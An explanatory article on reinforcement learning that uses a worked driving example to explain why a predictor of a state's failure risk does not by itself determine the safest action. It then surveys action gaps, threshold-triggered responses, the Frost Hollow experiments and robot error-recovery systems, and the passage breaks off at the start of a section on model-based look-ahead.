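# Converting failure predictions into control actions in reinforcement learning

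## The terms: failure, the risk of a state, the risk of an action, and policy

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to control something, such as a robot arm, a car in a simulator, or the dosing of a drug. Many of these tasks can fail in a way that ends the attempt, as when the robot falls over, the car crashes, or the patient dies. A program can learn from records of past attempts to predict such failures, often some way ahead, but the prediction doesn't specify which action to take. Suppose an alarm in a car signals that a crash is likely. Braking might prevent it, but if a lorry is close behind and the next lane is empty, braking might cause a crash that changing lanes would avoid. The alarm gives one number for the risk of the situation, but the driver needs to know the risk of each action to choose between them.

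### States, actions and policies

A state, s, is a complete description of the situation at one moment. For a car, that means its position and speed, the grip of the road, and the positions and speeds of other road users. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's vocabulary, distinguishes the state from an observation, which may leave things out, and notes that the usual notation has s where the symbol for the observation should be. The distinction matters for predicting failure because a camera that cannot detect ice returns the same image for a safe bend and a dangerously icy one, so a predictor that works from the image must give both the same score.

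An action, a, is anything the controller can choose to do at a given moment, such as braking or swerving. A policy, π, is the rule for choosing actions. It may specify one action for each state, or it may give each action a probability, π(a|s), and select one at random according to those probabilities. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, written as a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′. The standard theory assumes that, given s and a, nothing earlier in the episode affects this probability.

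A dynamics model approximates P. An engineer can derive one from physics or fit one to recorded transitions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) fit a group of neural networks, each of which takes a state and an action and returns a mean and a spread for the next state. A dynamics model predicts the next state but does not rate it as good or bad.

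### Failure

A failure is an undesired event that ends the episode. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) defines failure as entering one of a set of error states, at which point control stops. It also allows a separate set of terminal states in which the episode ends harmlessly, such as when a car reaches its destination. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) uses the same scheme and ties error states to damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or anything outside it.

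Thomas and colleagues leave it to the engineer to decide which states belong in the set. Their examples are a robot that collides with itself at speed, a car on the wrong side of the road and a patient whose blood glucose spikes. The engineer does not have to mark the states that lead up to such events. In one of their illustrations, a car has not yet hit a pedestrian but can no longer stop in time. The car is still in an ordinary state, although failure is certain from there, and the predictor must identify such states.

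Much of reinforcement learning uses "risk" to mean the spread of possible returns, where the return is the total reward that an episode earns. Geibel and Wysotzki use it to mean only the chance of ending in an error state. A policy can be very risky in their sense without having a wider spread of returns. In one of their small grid worlds, a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance in its returns than one that headed for the goal.

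### The risk of a state and the risk of an action

State risk, V_F(s), is the probability of eventual failure from state s if the controller follows a stated policy π:

V_F(s) = Pr(the episode reaches an error state | it starts in s and follows π)

The risk of a state is 1 if it is an error state and 0 if it is a terminal state without an error. The risk of any other state depends on the actions the policy takes from there.

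Geibel and Wysotzki show that this probability is also an expected total cost. The cost is 1 when an episode enters an error state and 0 on every other step. Since an error state ends the episode, the total is 1 if the episode reaches an error state and 0 otherwise, so the average total equals the probability of reaching one. State risk is therefore a value function, the field's name for an expected long-run total, and existing methods for learning value functions apply to it with little change.

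Action risk, Q_F(s,a), is the probability of eventual failure if the controller takes action a in state s and follows the stated policy from then on. The action need not be one that the policy would have picked. For any state in which the episode is still running,

Q_F(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) V_F(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

In words: look at where the action might lead, and average the state risks found there. State risk is in turn the average of action risk over the actions of the policy:

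V_F(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q_F(s,a), summed over the actions a.

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. For risk, the advantage is V_F(s) − Q_F(s,a), which is positive when the action is safer than the policy's average.

Most papers count rewards rather than failures, which reverses the signs. In the usual definitions, given in OpenAI's guide, V and Q are expected returns, higher is better, and the advantage is Q − V. The two versions match if a failure earns a reward of −1 and everything else earns 0, with no discounting. The value of a state is then −V_F(s), the value of an action is −Q_F(s,a), and Q − V equals V_F − Q_F, the same advantage as before. Maximising Q therefore means minimising Q_F. This only works if the reward depends on failure alone. If the total also includes fuel, speed and comfort, the probability of a crash can no longer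 be read from it, which is one of the reasons Geibel and Wysotzki give for keeping risk as a separate function.

Suppose a driver can get into five situations, A to E, and can either brake or swerve in each. Nothing the driver does afterwards changes the outcome, so each action has a fixed probability of a crash in each situation. The driver in the table picks each action half the time.

| Situation | Q_F if braking | Q_F if swerving | V_F, each action half the time | Advantage of braking |
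|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 |

For A, the sum is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.4. An alarm that has learned state risk for this driver shows only the values in the fourth column.

### How a predictor learns the risk of a state

The most direct method is to label states with outcomes. After recording many episodes, we label every state 1 if its episode failed and 0 if it did not. We then use supervised learning to fit a function that takes a state and returns a number close to its label. If the coin-flipping driver passes through situation A a thousand times, about 400 of the labels will be 1, and the number that fits all thousand labels best is their average, about 0.4.

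Bootstrapping does not wait for the ending. It trains each prediction towards the prediction made one step later. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explains it with a weather forecaster who estimates every day whether it will rain on Saturday. Say the forecaster gives 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. Bootstrapping raises the estimate for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's figure is in. Outcome labelling has to keep Monday's observations until Saturday, and may then move the estimate either way, depending on whether it rained. For state risk the update is

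V_F(s) ← V_F(s) + α [target − V_F(s)],

where α is a small step size. The target is 1 if the next state is a failure, 0 if the episode has just ended harmlessly, and V_F(s′) in all other cases.

An estimated risk can be a better training target than the observed outcome, as Sutton illustrates with a board game. A player knows from long experience that a certain bad position loses 90% of the time. One day a position the player has never seen before leads to the bad one, and the player wins anyway. Labelling by outcome treats the new position as a win, while bootstrapping treats it as a probable loss because it led to the bad position, which is surely the more sensible lesson to take from one lucky game. Similarly, if the driver's blind bend leads to situation D for the first time and no crash follows, the outcome label for the bend is 0, while the bootstrapped target is 0.9, the estimated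 risk of D. With a current estimate of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, bootstrapping raises the bend's estimated risk to 0.54 and outcome labelling lowers it to 0.45.

Sutton also compared the methods on a small problem where the true probabilities are known. A marker starts in the middle of a row of seven positions and steps left or right with equal probability until it reaches an end. The learner predicts the probability of finishing at the right-hand end from each position. If that end represents a crash, this probability is the risk of the state, and its true values across the five inner positions are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and tried a range of mixtures between pure labelling and pure bootstrapping. When the learner went over each set repeatedly until its estimates settled, every mixture with some bootstrapping beat pure labelling,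 and pure bootstrapping did best. With a single pass through the data, a mixture did best, because pure bootstrapping passes information about an outcome back only one position at a time.

This is because labelling fits the endings of those particular ten walks, including the effects of luck, whereas bootstrapping fits the steps between positions and works out what endings those steps imply. Bootstrapping helps only if the state description includes everything relevant. In Sutton's counterexample, the bad position always leads to a win when the player reaches it from the new one. Bootstrapping then learns the wrong estimate, because the description of the bad position doesn't record the route. The same problem arises when the camera misses the ice. Bootstrapping would also carry any error in the estimate for D into the estimate for the bend.

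On a physical robot, the gap between the methods was smaller and slightly favoured outcome learning. In *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2011), a wheeled robot followed the walls of a pen about two metres across while a laptop learned 2,160 predictions of its sensor readings and related features, updating all of them ten times a second. These were not predictions of failure, but the learning rule was the same. For a light sensor whose reading peaked whenever the robot passed a lamp, a mixture with rather little bootstrapping did about as well as pure outcome learning, and both did slightly better than pure bootstrapping. The ranking in Sutton's toy result therefore does not hold in general. Bootstrapping still has the practical advantage of learning during the episode without storing everything that has happened since the start.

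The predictions also worked. After a couple of hours, the laptop's estimate for the light sensor rose before the robot reached the lamp and fell before it left. But the predictions did not affect the robot's path, because a fixed wall-following rule chose every action except for one in twenty, which was random.

### What the number depends on

A state risk given without further description is incomplete, and the policy is usually the first thing missing. The crash probability in situation A depends on how the driver chooses. If the driver brakes with probability p and otherwise swerves, the risk is 0.1p + 0.7(1 − p), which is 0.4 for a driver who flips a coin, 0.1 for one who always brakes and 0.7 for one who always swerves. The action risks in this example don't change with the policy, because nothing after the first choice affects the outcome. In most real problems they do change, because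 Q_F is the risk of taking an action and then following the policy for the rest of the episode.

A predictor learns the risk under the behaviour policy, which is the policy of whatever human or machine produced the training data. If it is trained on the coin-flipping driver, it will show 0.4 for situation A. If the driver then starts braking there every time, the true risk drops to 0.1, but the display keeps showing 0.4, the correct risk for the driver's old behaviour, until someone retrains the predictor on new episodes. An alarm that changes how people drive therefore tends to make its own predictions out of date. A similar problem occurred in the pen when overheating protection parked the robot beside the lamp to cool its motors. The predictions, learned mostly while the robot was moving, became poor for a while.

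Risk depends just as much on the time horizon. *EigenSafe* (2025), a framework for assessing the safety of robots, defines the safety probability as the chance that the system has not failed by the end of a given horizon. This probability can only stay the same or fall as the horizon lengthens. A machine with a 1% chance of failing at every step has a risk of about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred, and if it never stops running, it will fail with probability 1. The probability of eventual failure is therefore almost useless unless episodes can also end harmlessly.

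Many methods use a discount instead of a fixed horizon. They multiply a failure k steps away by γ^k, with γ a little below 1, so that distant failures count for less. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) does this in its safety critic, the part of the system that predicts failures, and describes the output as a discounted probability of failing in the future. With γ at 0.9, a crash that is certain to come in ten steps scores 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, the same as a 35% chance of a crash right now. The score therefore combines how likely a failure is with how soon it would come. Modayil and colleagues chose their discounts to set how far ahead each prediction reached. Their steps lasted a tenth of a second, and discounts of 0, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9875 gave predictions that reached roughly 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds ahead. Geibel and Wysotzki set the discount for risk to 1, which keeps their figure a plain probability.

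Risk also depends on how failure is defined. Thomas and colleagues took a standard simulated task, in which a two-legged "half-cheetah" runs forwards, and added the condition that its head must not touch the ground. A predictor for the new version must also predict head contacts, which the original task did not count as failures. For the driver, counting scraped wing mirrors as crashes would raise most of the entries in the table without any change in the driving. Avoiding failure also differs from succeeding, since a robot that never moves may have a risk of zero but never reach its goal. Geibel and Wysotzki note that the chance of reaching the goal can be lower than one minus the risk when an episode may end up in a state that is neither goal nor error.

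### Calibration

Once the policy, the horizon and the rest are settled, it makes sense to ask whether the numbers are right. No single episode can show this, since a state scored 0.4 is followed either by a failure or by no failure. Calibration is the test for groups. Of all the states that a predictor scores 0.4, four in ten should go on to fail, of those scored 0.9, nine in ten, and so on along the scale. To check it, one collects fresh episodes under the same policy, sorts the visited states by score and counts the failures in each group. (Thomas and colleagues use the word differently: their dynamics model, which returns a set of possible next states, is calibrated if the set always contains the true one.)

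If the five situations come up equally often, the coin-flipping driver crashes 44% of the time overall. A predictor that outputs 0.44 in every situation is then perfectly calibrated and passes the test, even though it doesn't distinguish D from E. A good predictor has to separate dangerous states from safe ones as well as get the frequencies right.

Even a predictor that does both doesn't measure how well the driver chooses actions. Suppose the driver picks the worse action wherever there is one. The correct state risks are then 0.7, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2, and a predictor that outputs these values passes every check, even though the driver keeps swerving in situation A and braking in B. Judging a decision requires comparing the available actions, but the checks only compare the predicted risks with what happened under the policy the driver followed.

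A program can also choose the right action when its risk estimates are wrong. If it put the action risks in situation A at 0.3 for braking and 0.9 for swerving, both estimates would be 0.2 too high, but braking would still have the lower risk. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) deliberately trains a critic to overestimate the probability of failure, so that the system is cautious while it explores. Its rule compares the critic's score for an action with a threshold, so the size of the score matters, and inflated scores rule out some actions whose true risk is acceptable. Scores that are too low are more harmful because they let dangerous actions through. *Learning to be Safe* also filters actions by a threshold, so its safety guarantee assumes a critic that gives the true expected failure probability for every state and action it has experienced.

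## Why the risk of a state does not determine the best action

A controller can know V_F(s) exactly and still not know what to do. The argument runs as follows:

1. State risk is an average of action risks, weighted by how often the policy takes each action.
2. Different sets of action risks can have the same average, even when they differ in which action is safest.
3. A rule that receives only the state risk must treat any two states with the same risk alike.

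So no such rule can pick the safest action in every state.

Situations A, B and C from the driver's table prove that the risk of a state does not determine the best action. All three have a state risk of 0.4 for the coin-flipping driver, but braking is safer in A, swerving is safer in B, and in C it makes no difference. A rule that always chooses the same action when the display shows 0.4 is therefore wrong in either A or B. Randomising doesn't help if A and B are equally common. If the rule brakes with probability p, the crash risk is 0.1p + 0.7(1 − p) in A and 0.7p + 0.1(1 − p) in B, which averages 40% for any p, the same as the coin flip. A driver who knows which action is safer in each crashes 10% of the time. If A were much more common than B, always braking at 0.4 would beat the coin flip, but the display doesn't show how common each situation is.

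The problem also arises when the driver doesn't flip a coin. For a driver who brakes 60% of the time, the risk is 0.34 in A and 0.46 in B, so the display now shows different values for them. But the risk is also 0.34 in a new situation where braking has a risk of 0.5 and swerving 0.1. Swerving is safer there, while braking is safer in A. Even for a perfect driver, who always takes the safer action, the state risk is 0.1 in both A and B.

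The state risk gives one equation, but the risk of each action is a separate unknown, so the state risk generally does not determine the action risks. The exceptions are a state risk of 0, which means that every action the policy ever takes in that state is safe, and a state risk of 1, which means that every such action leads to failure.

### Reducible risk and the misplaced alarm

The reducible risk of a state is the amount by which the best available action would lower the risk, compared with what the policy does now:

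reducible risk = V_F(s) − the lowest Q_F(s,a) among the available actions.

This is the advantage of the safest action. The table lists this advantage for the coin-flipping driver, along with the behaviour of an alarm that sounds when the state risk exceeds 0.5.

| Situation | State risk | Lowest action risk | Reducible risk | Alarm set at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | silent |
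| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | silent |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | silent |
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | sounds |
| E | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | silent |

The alarm sounds only in D, where neither action helps. It stays silent in A and B, where the wrong choice raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.7, and in E, where braking would remove the risk. If the five situations are equally common, always taking the safer action instead of flipping a coin cuts the driver's crash rate from 44% to 30%, and all of that reduction comes from A, B and E.

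Moving the threshold doesn't fix this. At 0.3 the alarm sounds in A and B, but also in C and D, and it still misses E. No threshold can separate A from C, because their state risks are equal. D is close to a dead end, a state from which failure follows whatever the driver does, but an alarm there may still be useful for other purposes, such as tightening the seat belts.

Reducible risk depends on the policy. It is 0 for a driver who always brakes in A and 0.6 for one who always swerves there. Other measures describe how much the choice of action matters, regardless of how well the driver chooses. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the criticality of a state as the variability of the expected return across the available actions, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means all actions are equally good.

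*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead measures the reward lost when a random action replaces the policy's own, and gives an example in which variance misleads. Suppose there are 21 actions. In one state, the policy's action earns 100 and the other twenty earn −100. In another, the rewards are spread evenly from −100 to 100, and the policy again takes the action worth 100. Departing from the policy loses 200 in the first state and about 100 in the second, but the variance is about 1,814 in the first and 3,667 in the second, so variance ranks the states in the wrong order. In situation A, a driver who always brakes has nothing to gain by changing actions, but replacing the braking with a coin flip would raise the risk from 0.1 to 0.4. That increase may be the more useful number for a driver who is sometimes distracted.

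A safety system that overrides the driver has the same problem as the alarm if it considers only the risk of the intended action. The system in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) compares that risk with the risk of a backup policy, such as braking, and takes over only if the intended action is riskier by more than a set margin. With a margin of 0.1, it overrides a driver who is about to swerve in A, where swerving has a risk of 0.7 and braking 0.1. In D the two risks are equal, so it does nothing. A rule that blocked every action with a risk above 0.5 would block both actions in D. The paper criticises rules of that kind, including those in *Learning to be Safe* and *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, as potentially too conservative where the backup is useless. But because its own system compares the intended action only with the backup, it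 would let the driver brake in B at a risk of 0.7, since the backup would also brake.

### Action gaps

Learning a number for each action removes the ambiguity, but the numbers must be accurate enough to rank the actions correctly. How accurate they must be depends on the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. For the driver, the gap is 0.6 in A and B, 0 in C and D, and 0.2 in E. Unlike reducible risk, the gap doesn't depend on how often the driver chooses each action.

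In *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand (2011) tried to explain why programs often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still far off. With two actions, the program picks the right one whenever the error in each estimate is less than half the gap between the actions' true values. In situation A, each estimate can be wrong by almost 0.3 without changing the choice, while in E the limit is 0.1. If the gap is tiny, the program may well choose the wrong action, but that action is almost as good as the right one.

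His bound on the loss follows from the same two facts. Let ε be the largest error in any estimate. A wrong choice is possible only where the gap is at most 2ε, and it then costs at most 2ε. Suppose that the share of states with a gap between 0 and t is no more than c·t^ζ, where a larger ζ means that small gaps are rarer. The average cost of one decision is then at most

2ε × c(2ε)^ζ = c(2ε)^(1+ζ).

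The loss over a whole run is at most this figure times a constant, which accounts for later steps and for how far the program's policy strays from the states that an optimal policy visits. Halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter if ζ = 1, but only to a half if ζ = 0, which amounts to no assumption about the gaps. In a simulated chain of 500 states, Farahmand found that the error shrank roughly as 0.95^k over k rounds of computation and the loss roughly as 0.95^(1.85k). At those rates, fifty rounds reduce the error to about 8% of its starting value and the loss to about 1%.

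This is reassuring when there are few decisions and most gaps are wide, but much less so when a controller makes many small decisions. Suppose a car's computer chooses an action ten times a second, and braking now instead of a tenth of a second later cuts the crash risk from 0.40 to 0.39. A predictor with an average error of 0.02 would do very well on most tests, but it could estimate the risk at 0.41 for braking and 0.38 for waiting, and the computer would then wait. That mistake adds only 0.01 to the crash risk, but the computer may repeat it at each step until it is too late to brake.

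Langford and Zadrozny (2005), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning Performance to Classification Performance*, prove that a policy's total shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls from its individual choices, with each choice judged as if the policy acted perfectly from then on. For example, twenty choices with a shortfall of 0.01 each produce a total shortfall of 0.2.

*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the danger with a program that has an endless supply of cake. Eating some earns a reward of 1 but leads half the time to a permanently bad state, while abstaining earns nothing. In the example, abstaining is better by a small amount, ε. An estimation error of ε can therefore lead the program to eat whenever it can, which is the worst policy. The gap is so small partly because the value of eating is usually calculated as if the program will eat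 once and then always abstain. The paper's modified learning rule calculates it as if the program will keep eating for as long as it stays in the same state. This widens the gap to ε/(1 − γ/2), nearly double when the discount γ is close to 1, without changing which action is best.

In one test of the gap-widening rule, a simulated bicycle had to stay upright and reach a goal a kilometre away. Each step lasted a hundredth of a second, and a successful ride typically took 50,000 steps or more, so a single action made hardly any difference. The program needed fewer rounds of computation to learn to balance and to reach the goal than it did with the standard rule, which at first produced policies that circled the goal forever. On 60 Atari video games, a related gap-widening rule did significantly better than the standard one on 37 and worse on one. It also produced lower and more realistic value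 estimates, so the wider gaps may not account for all of the improvement.

The action gap can be much smaller than the state value. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play another Atari game, Seaquest, and found an average state value of about 15 and an average action gap of about 0.04. A 1% error in the value would be 0.15, nearly four times the gap. Such an error could change the ranking of the actions unless it were the same for all of them.

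The ranking of actions often changes during training. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that a handful of updates could change the top-ranked action in a large fraction of states. They think the most likely cause is noisy updates to deep networks, and suggest that the changes may help by making the program try more actions. That could be useful in a video game but is undesirable in a car. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) found that spreading each correction across all the actions widened the gap between action values, relative to their size, in most of the Atari games tested.

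### Would a richer description of the state help?

Suppose a camera shows a lorry close behind the car in B and a blocked lane beside it in A. This better description of the state distinguishes the two situations, but their risk alone still does not determine the best action.

The proof concerns rules that receive the state risk, which stays at 0.4 in both situations however much detail is added to the description. A sufficiently detailed description does determine the best action, and the camera image distinguishes A from B. But choosing an action also requires information about what braking does when there is a lorry behind, and that can come only from the outcomes of actions or from someone who already knows the right action.

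Langford and Zadrozny show that a program can choose an action from a description without estimating values, by treating each decision as a classification problem. Their result assumes that the classifiers are accurate and does not include a method for obtaining the correct labels, though one of their suggestions is to ask a human who knows the best action.

A network trained only to predict state risk may also discard details needed to choose an action. Since A and B have the same target, 0.4, training does not reward the network for distinguishing them. Wang and colleagues built a network with one part for the value of the state and another for the advantages of the actions. In the driving game Enduro, they examined which areas of the screen affected each part. The value part responded to the horizon, where new cars appear, and to the score. The advantage part hardly responded to the image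 when the road ahead was clear, but did respond to a car immediately in front. This is only an illustration, since they showed it for two moments in one game, but it fits their remark that steering left or right matters only when a collision is imminent.

State risks can identify the best action if the state description includes the action. In A, the risk is 0.1 for a state in which the driver's foot is already on the brake and 0.7 for one in which the wheel is already turning. Comparing these risks correctly favors braking, but they are the risks of the actions themselves.

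### Would a more accurate predictor help?

Even a perfect predictor of state risk outputs 0.4 in both A and B, because that is the correct value. A more accurate risk estimate for the current state therefore doesn't help the controller choose an action. Accurate estimates for the possible next states are more useful, because a controller with a dynamics model can predict where each action leads and compare the risks of those states.

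Even with look-ahead, the state values must describe what good behaviour would achieve. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) constructs a case in which they don't. If we ignore the discount, one next state is worth 1 if the program acts well from there, but has a lower learned value, say 0.8. Another next state is worth 0.81. Look-ahead picks the second state and loses 0.19. The same could happen to a driver if the predictor learned the risk of a clear lane from people who drive badly in it.

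Nor does a better state value repair a wrong ranking in a system that already scores actions. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) separates the error in an action's estimate into two parts:

error in Q = error in V − error in the advantage.

Suppose a system estimates the risk of state A as 0.5 and the advantages as −0.1 for braking and +0.1 for swerving. Subtracting each advantage from the state risk gives action risks of 0.6 for braking and 0.4 for swerving, so the system swerves. Correcting the state risk to 0.4 lowers both action risks by 0.1, to 0.5 and 0.3, so the system still swerves.

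Accurately predicting the difference between actions does help, and a system can be trained to do this directly. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), which concerns AI agents that use software tools, adds a penalty to the usual training on outcomes. For two actions available at the same point, the penalty is zero if the predicted difference has the right sign and is at least as large as the real one. If the real difference is 0.6 and the prediction is 0.4 in the right direction, the penalty is 0.2. If the prediction is 0.1 in the wrong direction, the penalty is 0.7. But this training requires the outcomes of both actions from the same starting point, and ordinary driving records contain only the outcome of the action the driver took.

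Good state predictions can still speed up the learning of action values. *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values* (Daley, Nagarajan et al., 2025) compared a method that learned only action values with one that also learned state values and used them as training targets. On a small problem with four states and between 2 and 18 actions, the method that learned state values scaled better as the number of actions grew. However, its estimates were noisier, and the other method would have ended up more accurate with longer training. Both methods still had to learn a value for every action.

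### Do changes in risk reveal the right action?

If the driver brakes and the displayed risk drops from 0.4 to 0.1, braking looks like the right choice. This has a sound mathematical basis, because Q_F(s,a) is the average state risk after action a, so the average fall in risk equals the action's advantage. In A, braking lowers the risk by 0.3 on average and swerving raises it by 0.3.

To use this, the program needs a record of the action as well as the risk. The risk may fall whatever the driver does, for example if the lorry behind turns off the road. A single fall can also be luck. In B, braking is the worse action, but it avoids a crash three times in ten, and the risk then falls from 0.4 to 0. Only an average over many similar occasions reveals an action's advantage. That average comes too late for the original decision, but a training method can use it to improve later ones.

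A discounted score also rises as a failure gets closer, even if the failure's probability stays the same. With γ at 0.9, the certain crash that scored 0.35 from ten steps away scores about 0.39 one step later, although the driver's last action did not cause the rise. To remove this effect, the program has to multiply the later score by γ before comparing the two.

Changes in risk also don't measure the effect of actions that the driver never tries. A driver who always swerves in A has a state risk of 0.7 there, and the risk is still 0.7 on average after each swerve. The display is accurate, but it shows no trend and doesn't indicate that braking would cut the risk to 0.1.

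## Acting on a state prediction through fixed responses or a model

A controller that has only a state prediction needs another way to choose an action. A designer can choose one response in advance, or the controller can hand control to another system or a person. A controller with a dynamics model can compare the states its actions would lead to. The prediction can also be an input to a policy that learns from rewards how to use it.

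### A fixed response at a threshold

The simplest rule takes action a₁ whenever the prediction is above a threshold τ, and action a₂ otherwise. This is called Pavlovian control, after Pavlov's dogs, which learned to salivate at a sound that came before food. Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *The Frost Hollow Experiments*, credit the rule to Modayil and Sutton (2014), among others, and point out that this kind of learning changes only the timing of a response. For example, a car that brakes when the predicted risk is high can learn to brake sooner, but it can't learn to swerve instead.

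Suppose the coin-flipping driver adopts the rule "brake when the risk is 0.4 or more" and otherwise drives as before. The display shows 0.4 in situations A, B and C and 0.9 in D, so the driver now brakes in all four. This cuts the risk in A to 0.1, raises it in B to 0.7, and makes no difference in C or D. The rule doesn't lower the average risk if A and B are equally common, and neither would any other fixed response to 0.4.

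But if A is nine times as common as B, the average risk over the two falls to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16. A fixed response therefore relies on most alarms coming from situations where it helps. Animals face the same problem. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) note in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* that Pavlovian responses can work against an animal's own interests, both in experiments and in nature.

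The designer also has to set the threshold. *Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making* (Butcher, Brenneis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best setting depends on the prediction's timescale and accuracy and on how long the response takes to work. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the prediction for a crash that is certain to happen passes a threshold of 0.5 six steps before it (0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48), which is too late if the car needs ten steps to stop.

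Lowering the threshold to 0.3 gives eleven steps' warning. But the alarm then also sounds when the chance of an immediate crash is, say, 31%, and about seven in ten of those alarms are false. A predictor that better distinguishes real dangers from false ones eases this trade-off but doesn't improve the response.

### The Frost Hollow experiments

Frost Hollow is a small game for testing warnings of this kind. The player collects heat in a sunbeam at the centre of a glade. A cold wind sometimes blows, and a player who is not under the trees at the edge loses all the collected heat. In the simpler version, the glade is a row of seven positions with the sunbeam in the middle and shelter at each end, three steps away. When the wind is regular, it returns every ten time steps and blows for two. A point requires twelve time steps in the sunbeam, more than one calm spell allows, so the player has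 to take shelter and come back.

Pilarski and colleagues used two programs to control the player. One learned to predict the wind using only an internal clock and a signal showing whether the wind was blowing. It sent a one-bit warning when its prediction crossed a fixed threshold. In one version, it predicted the number of steps until the next gust and sent the warning when that number was three or fewer, since the player needed three steps to reach shelter. The other program received this warning along with the player's position, heat and the current wind, and used the points it scored to learn which way to move. Only the rule for turning predictions into warnings was fixed, so the experiment did not test a pure reflex.

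The second program scored nothing without warnings, but it scored consistently with most of the learned predictors, even when the time between gusts varied at random or drifted. When the wind was regular, the predictions settled within about 500 steps. The countdown predictor started with an estimate of zero steps to the next gust, so it gave constant false alarms for roughly the first hundred steps. A clock that ran on a fixed cycle worked well for a regular wind but was useless for an irregular one, because it did not restart after each gust.

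Accurate warnings did not always help. In one variant, eight steps in the sunbeam were enough to earn a point, so with a regular wind the player could stay there. The learner without a predictor found this strategy and did better than one that received perfect warnings. The researchers suggest that learning to ignore a signal is harder than learning without it.

*Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents* (Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues, 2021) replaced the second program with a person, who wore a virtual reality headset and felt the warning as a vibration in one hand. He could not get out of the wind's way if the warning came less than 0.89 seconds before it. When the gusts were regular, a predictor with a coarse clock gave useful warnings after two gusts, while one with a finer clock needed six or seven.

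When the gusts came at random intervals, the wind hit the participant less often with the coarse-clock predictor than with the fine-clock one, but he also spent less time in the sunbeam. His scores with the two predictors did not differ significantly. He seems to have gained safety by giving up heat, but this was a pilot study whose only participant was a member of the research team.

### Handing over control

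An alarm could also make the car hand the wheel, at a risk of 0.4 or more, to an instructor who can see the lorry behind and the blocked lane. The instructor would brake in A and swerve in B, so the risk would be 0.1 in both. If the five situations are equally common, the crash rate falls from 44% to 32%, close to the 30% that comes from always choosing the safer action. With the fixed braking response, the same alarm leaves the rate at 44%. The improvement comes entirely from what the instructor knows, and the takeovers in C and D don't lower the crash rate.

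What supplies the action depends on the kind of handover:

- A stop is itself the action, and the designer has chosen it in advance. It suits a robot arm that can safely freeze, but not a car with a lorry close behind.
- A retry hands control back to the same policy. It can work if the first attempt was unlucky, but probably not if the cause is still there.
- A planner works out a new action or sequence of actions from the current situation, so it needs some knowledge of what the actions do.
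- A person chooses the action, but needs enough warning to understand the situation first.

Recent robot systems often combine several of these approaches. They mostly respond after an error, such as dropping an object, when the robot may still be able to correct it before the whole attempt fails. Some robots learn separate recovery movements, while others use a general-purpose model.

*FRAMES* (Periasami, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated humanoid robot that carries boxes. About once a second, a monitor based on a vision-language model compares camera images and contact readings with those from the start of the current movement. If the monitor detects an error, it stops the movement and sends a description of the problem to a recovery program, which chooses the next action from the robot's list of skills. The program might repeat a grasp with different hand positions, or release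 a box that the robot is holding badly.

In 100 trials, the monitor detected 48 of 50 errors and raised false alarms in 4 of 50 successful movements. A person operated the robot in these trials so that the researchers could test the monitor on its own. They had not yet evaluated the full system, so the results don't measure how often the recovery program picks a good action.

*FastHarness* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) did test a full system. A vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions, normally controls the robot. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, reviews some of the VLA's proposed actions until it detects an error, then reviews all of them and guides corrections, such as picking up a dropped bottle again. If the corrections fail, the system selects an earlier stage of the task that GPT-6 Astra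 has verified, and the VLA generates new movements to reach that stage from the current situation.

Across four simulated tasks, the average success rate was 97%, compared with 80% for an earlier system that used the same two models and reviewed every proposal. The earlier system's figure comes from a separate report, and the whole improvement came from two tasks, one of which had only nine runs. The reviewer also missed a failure in one attempt to fold clothes, checking the robot 20 times without starting a recovery. Even the later runs took 52 minutes on average, and in the two tasks with a breakdown of the time, the reviewer accounted for over 80% of it, so this kind of review is too slow for urgent failures such as an imminent car crash.

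### Looking ahead with a model

With a dynamics model, the controller can work out an action risk from state risks. It uses the equation that defines action risk, but with estimates in place of the true values:

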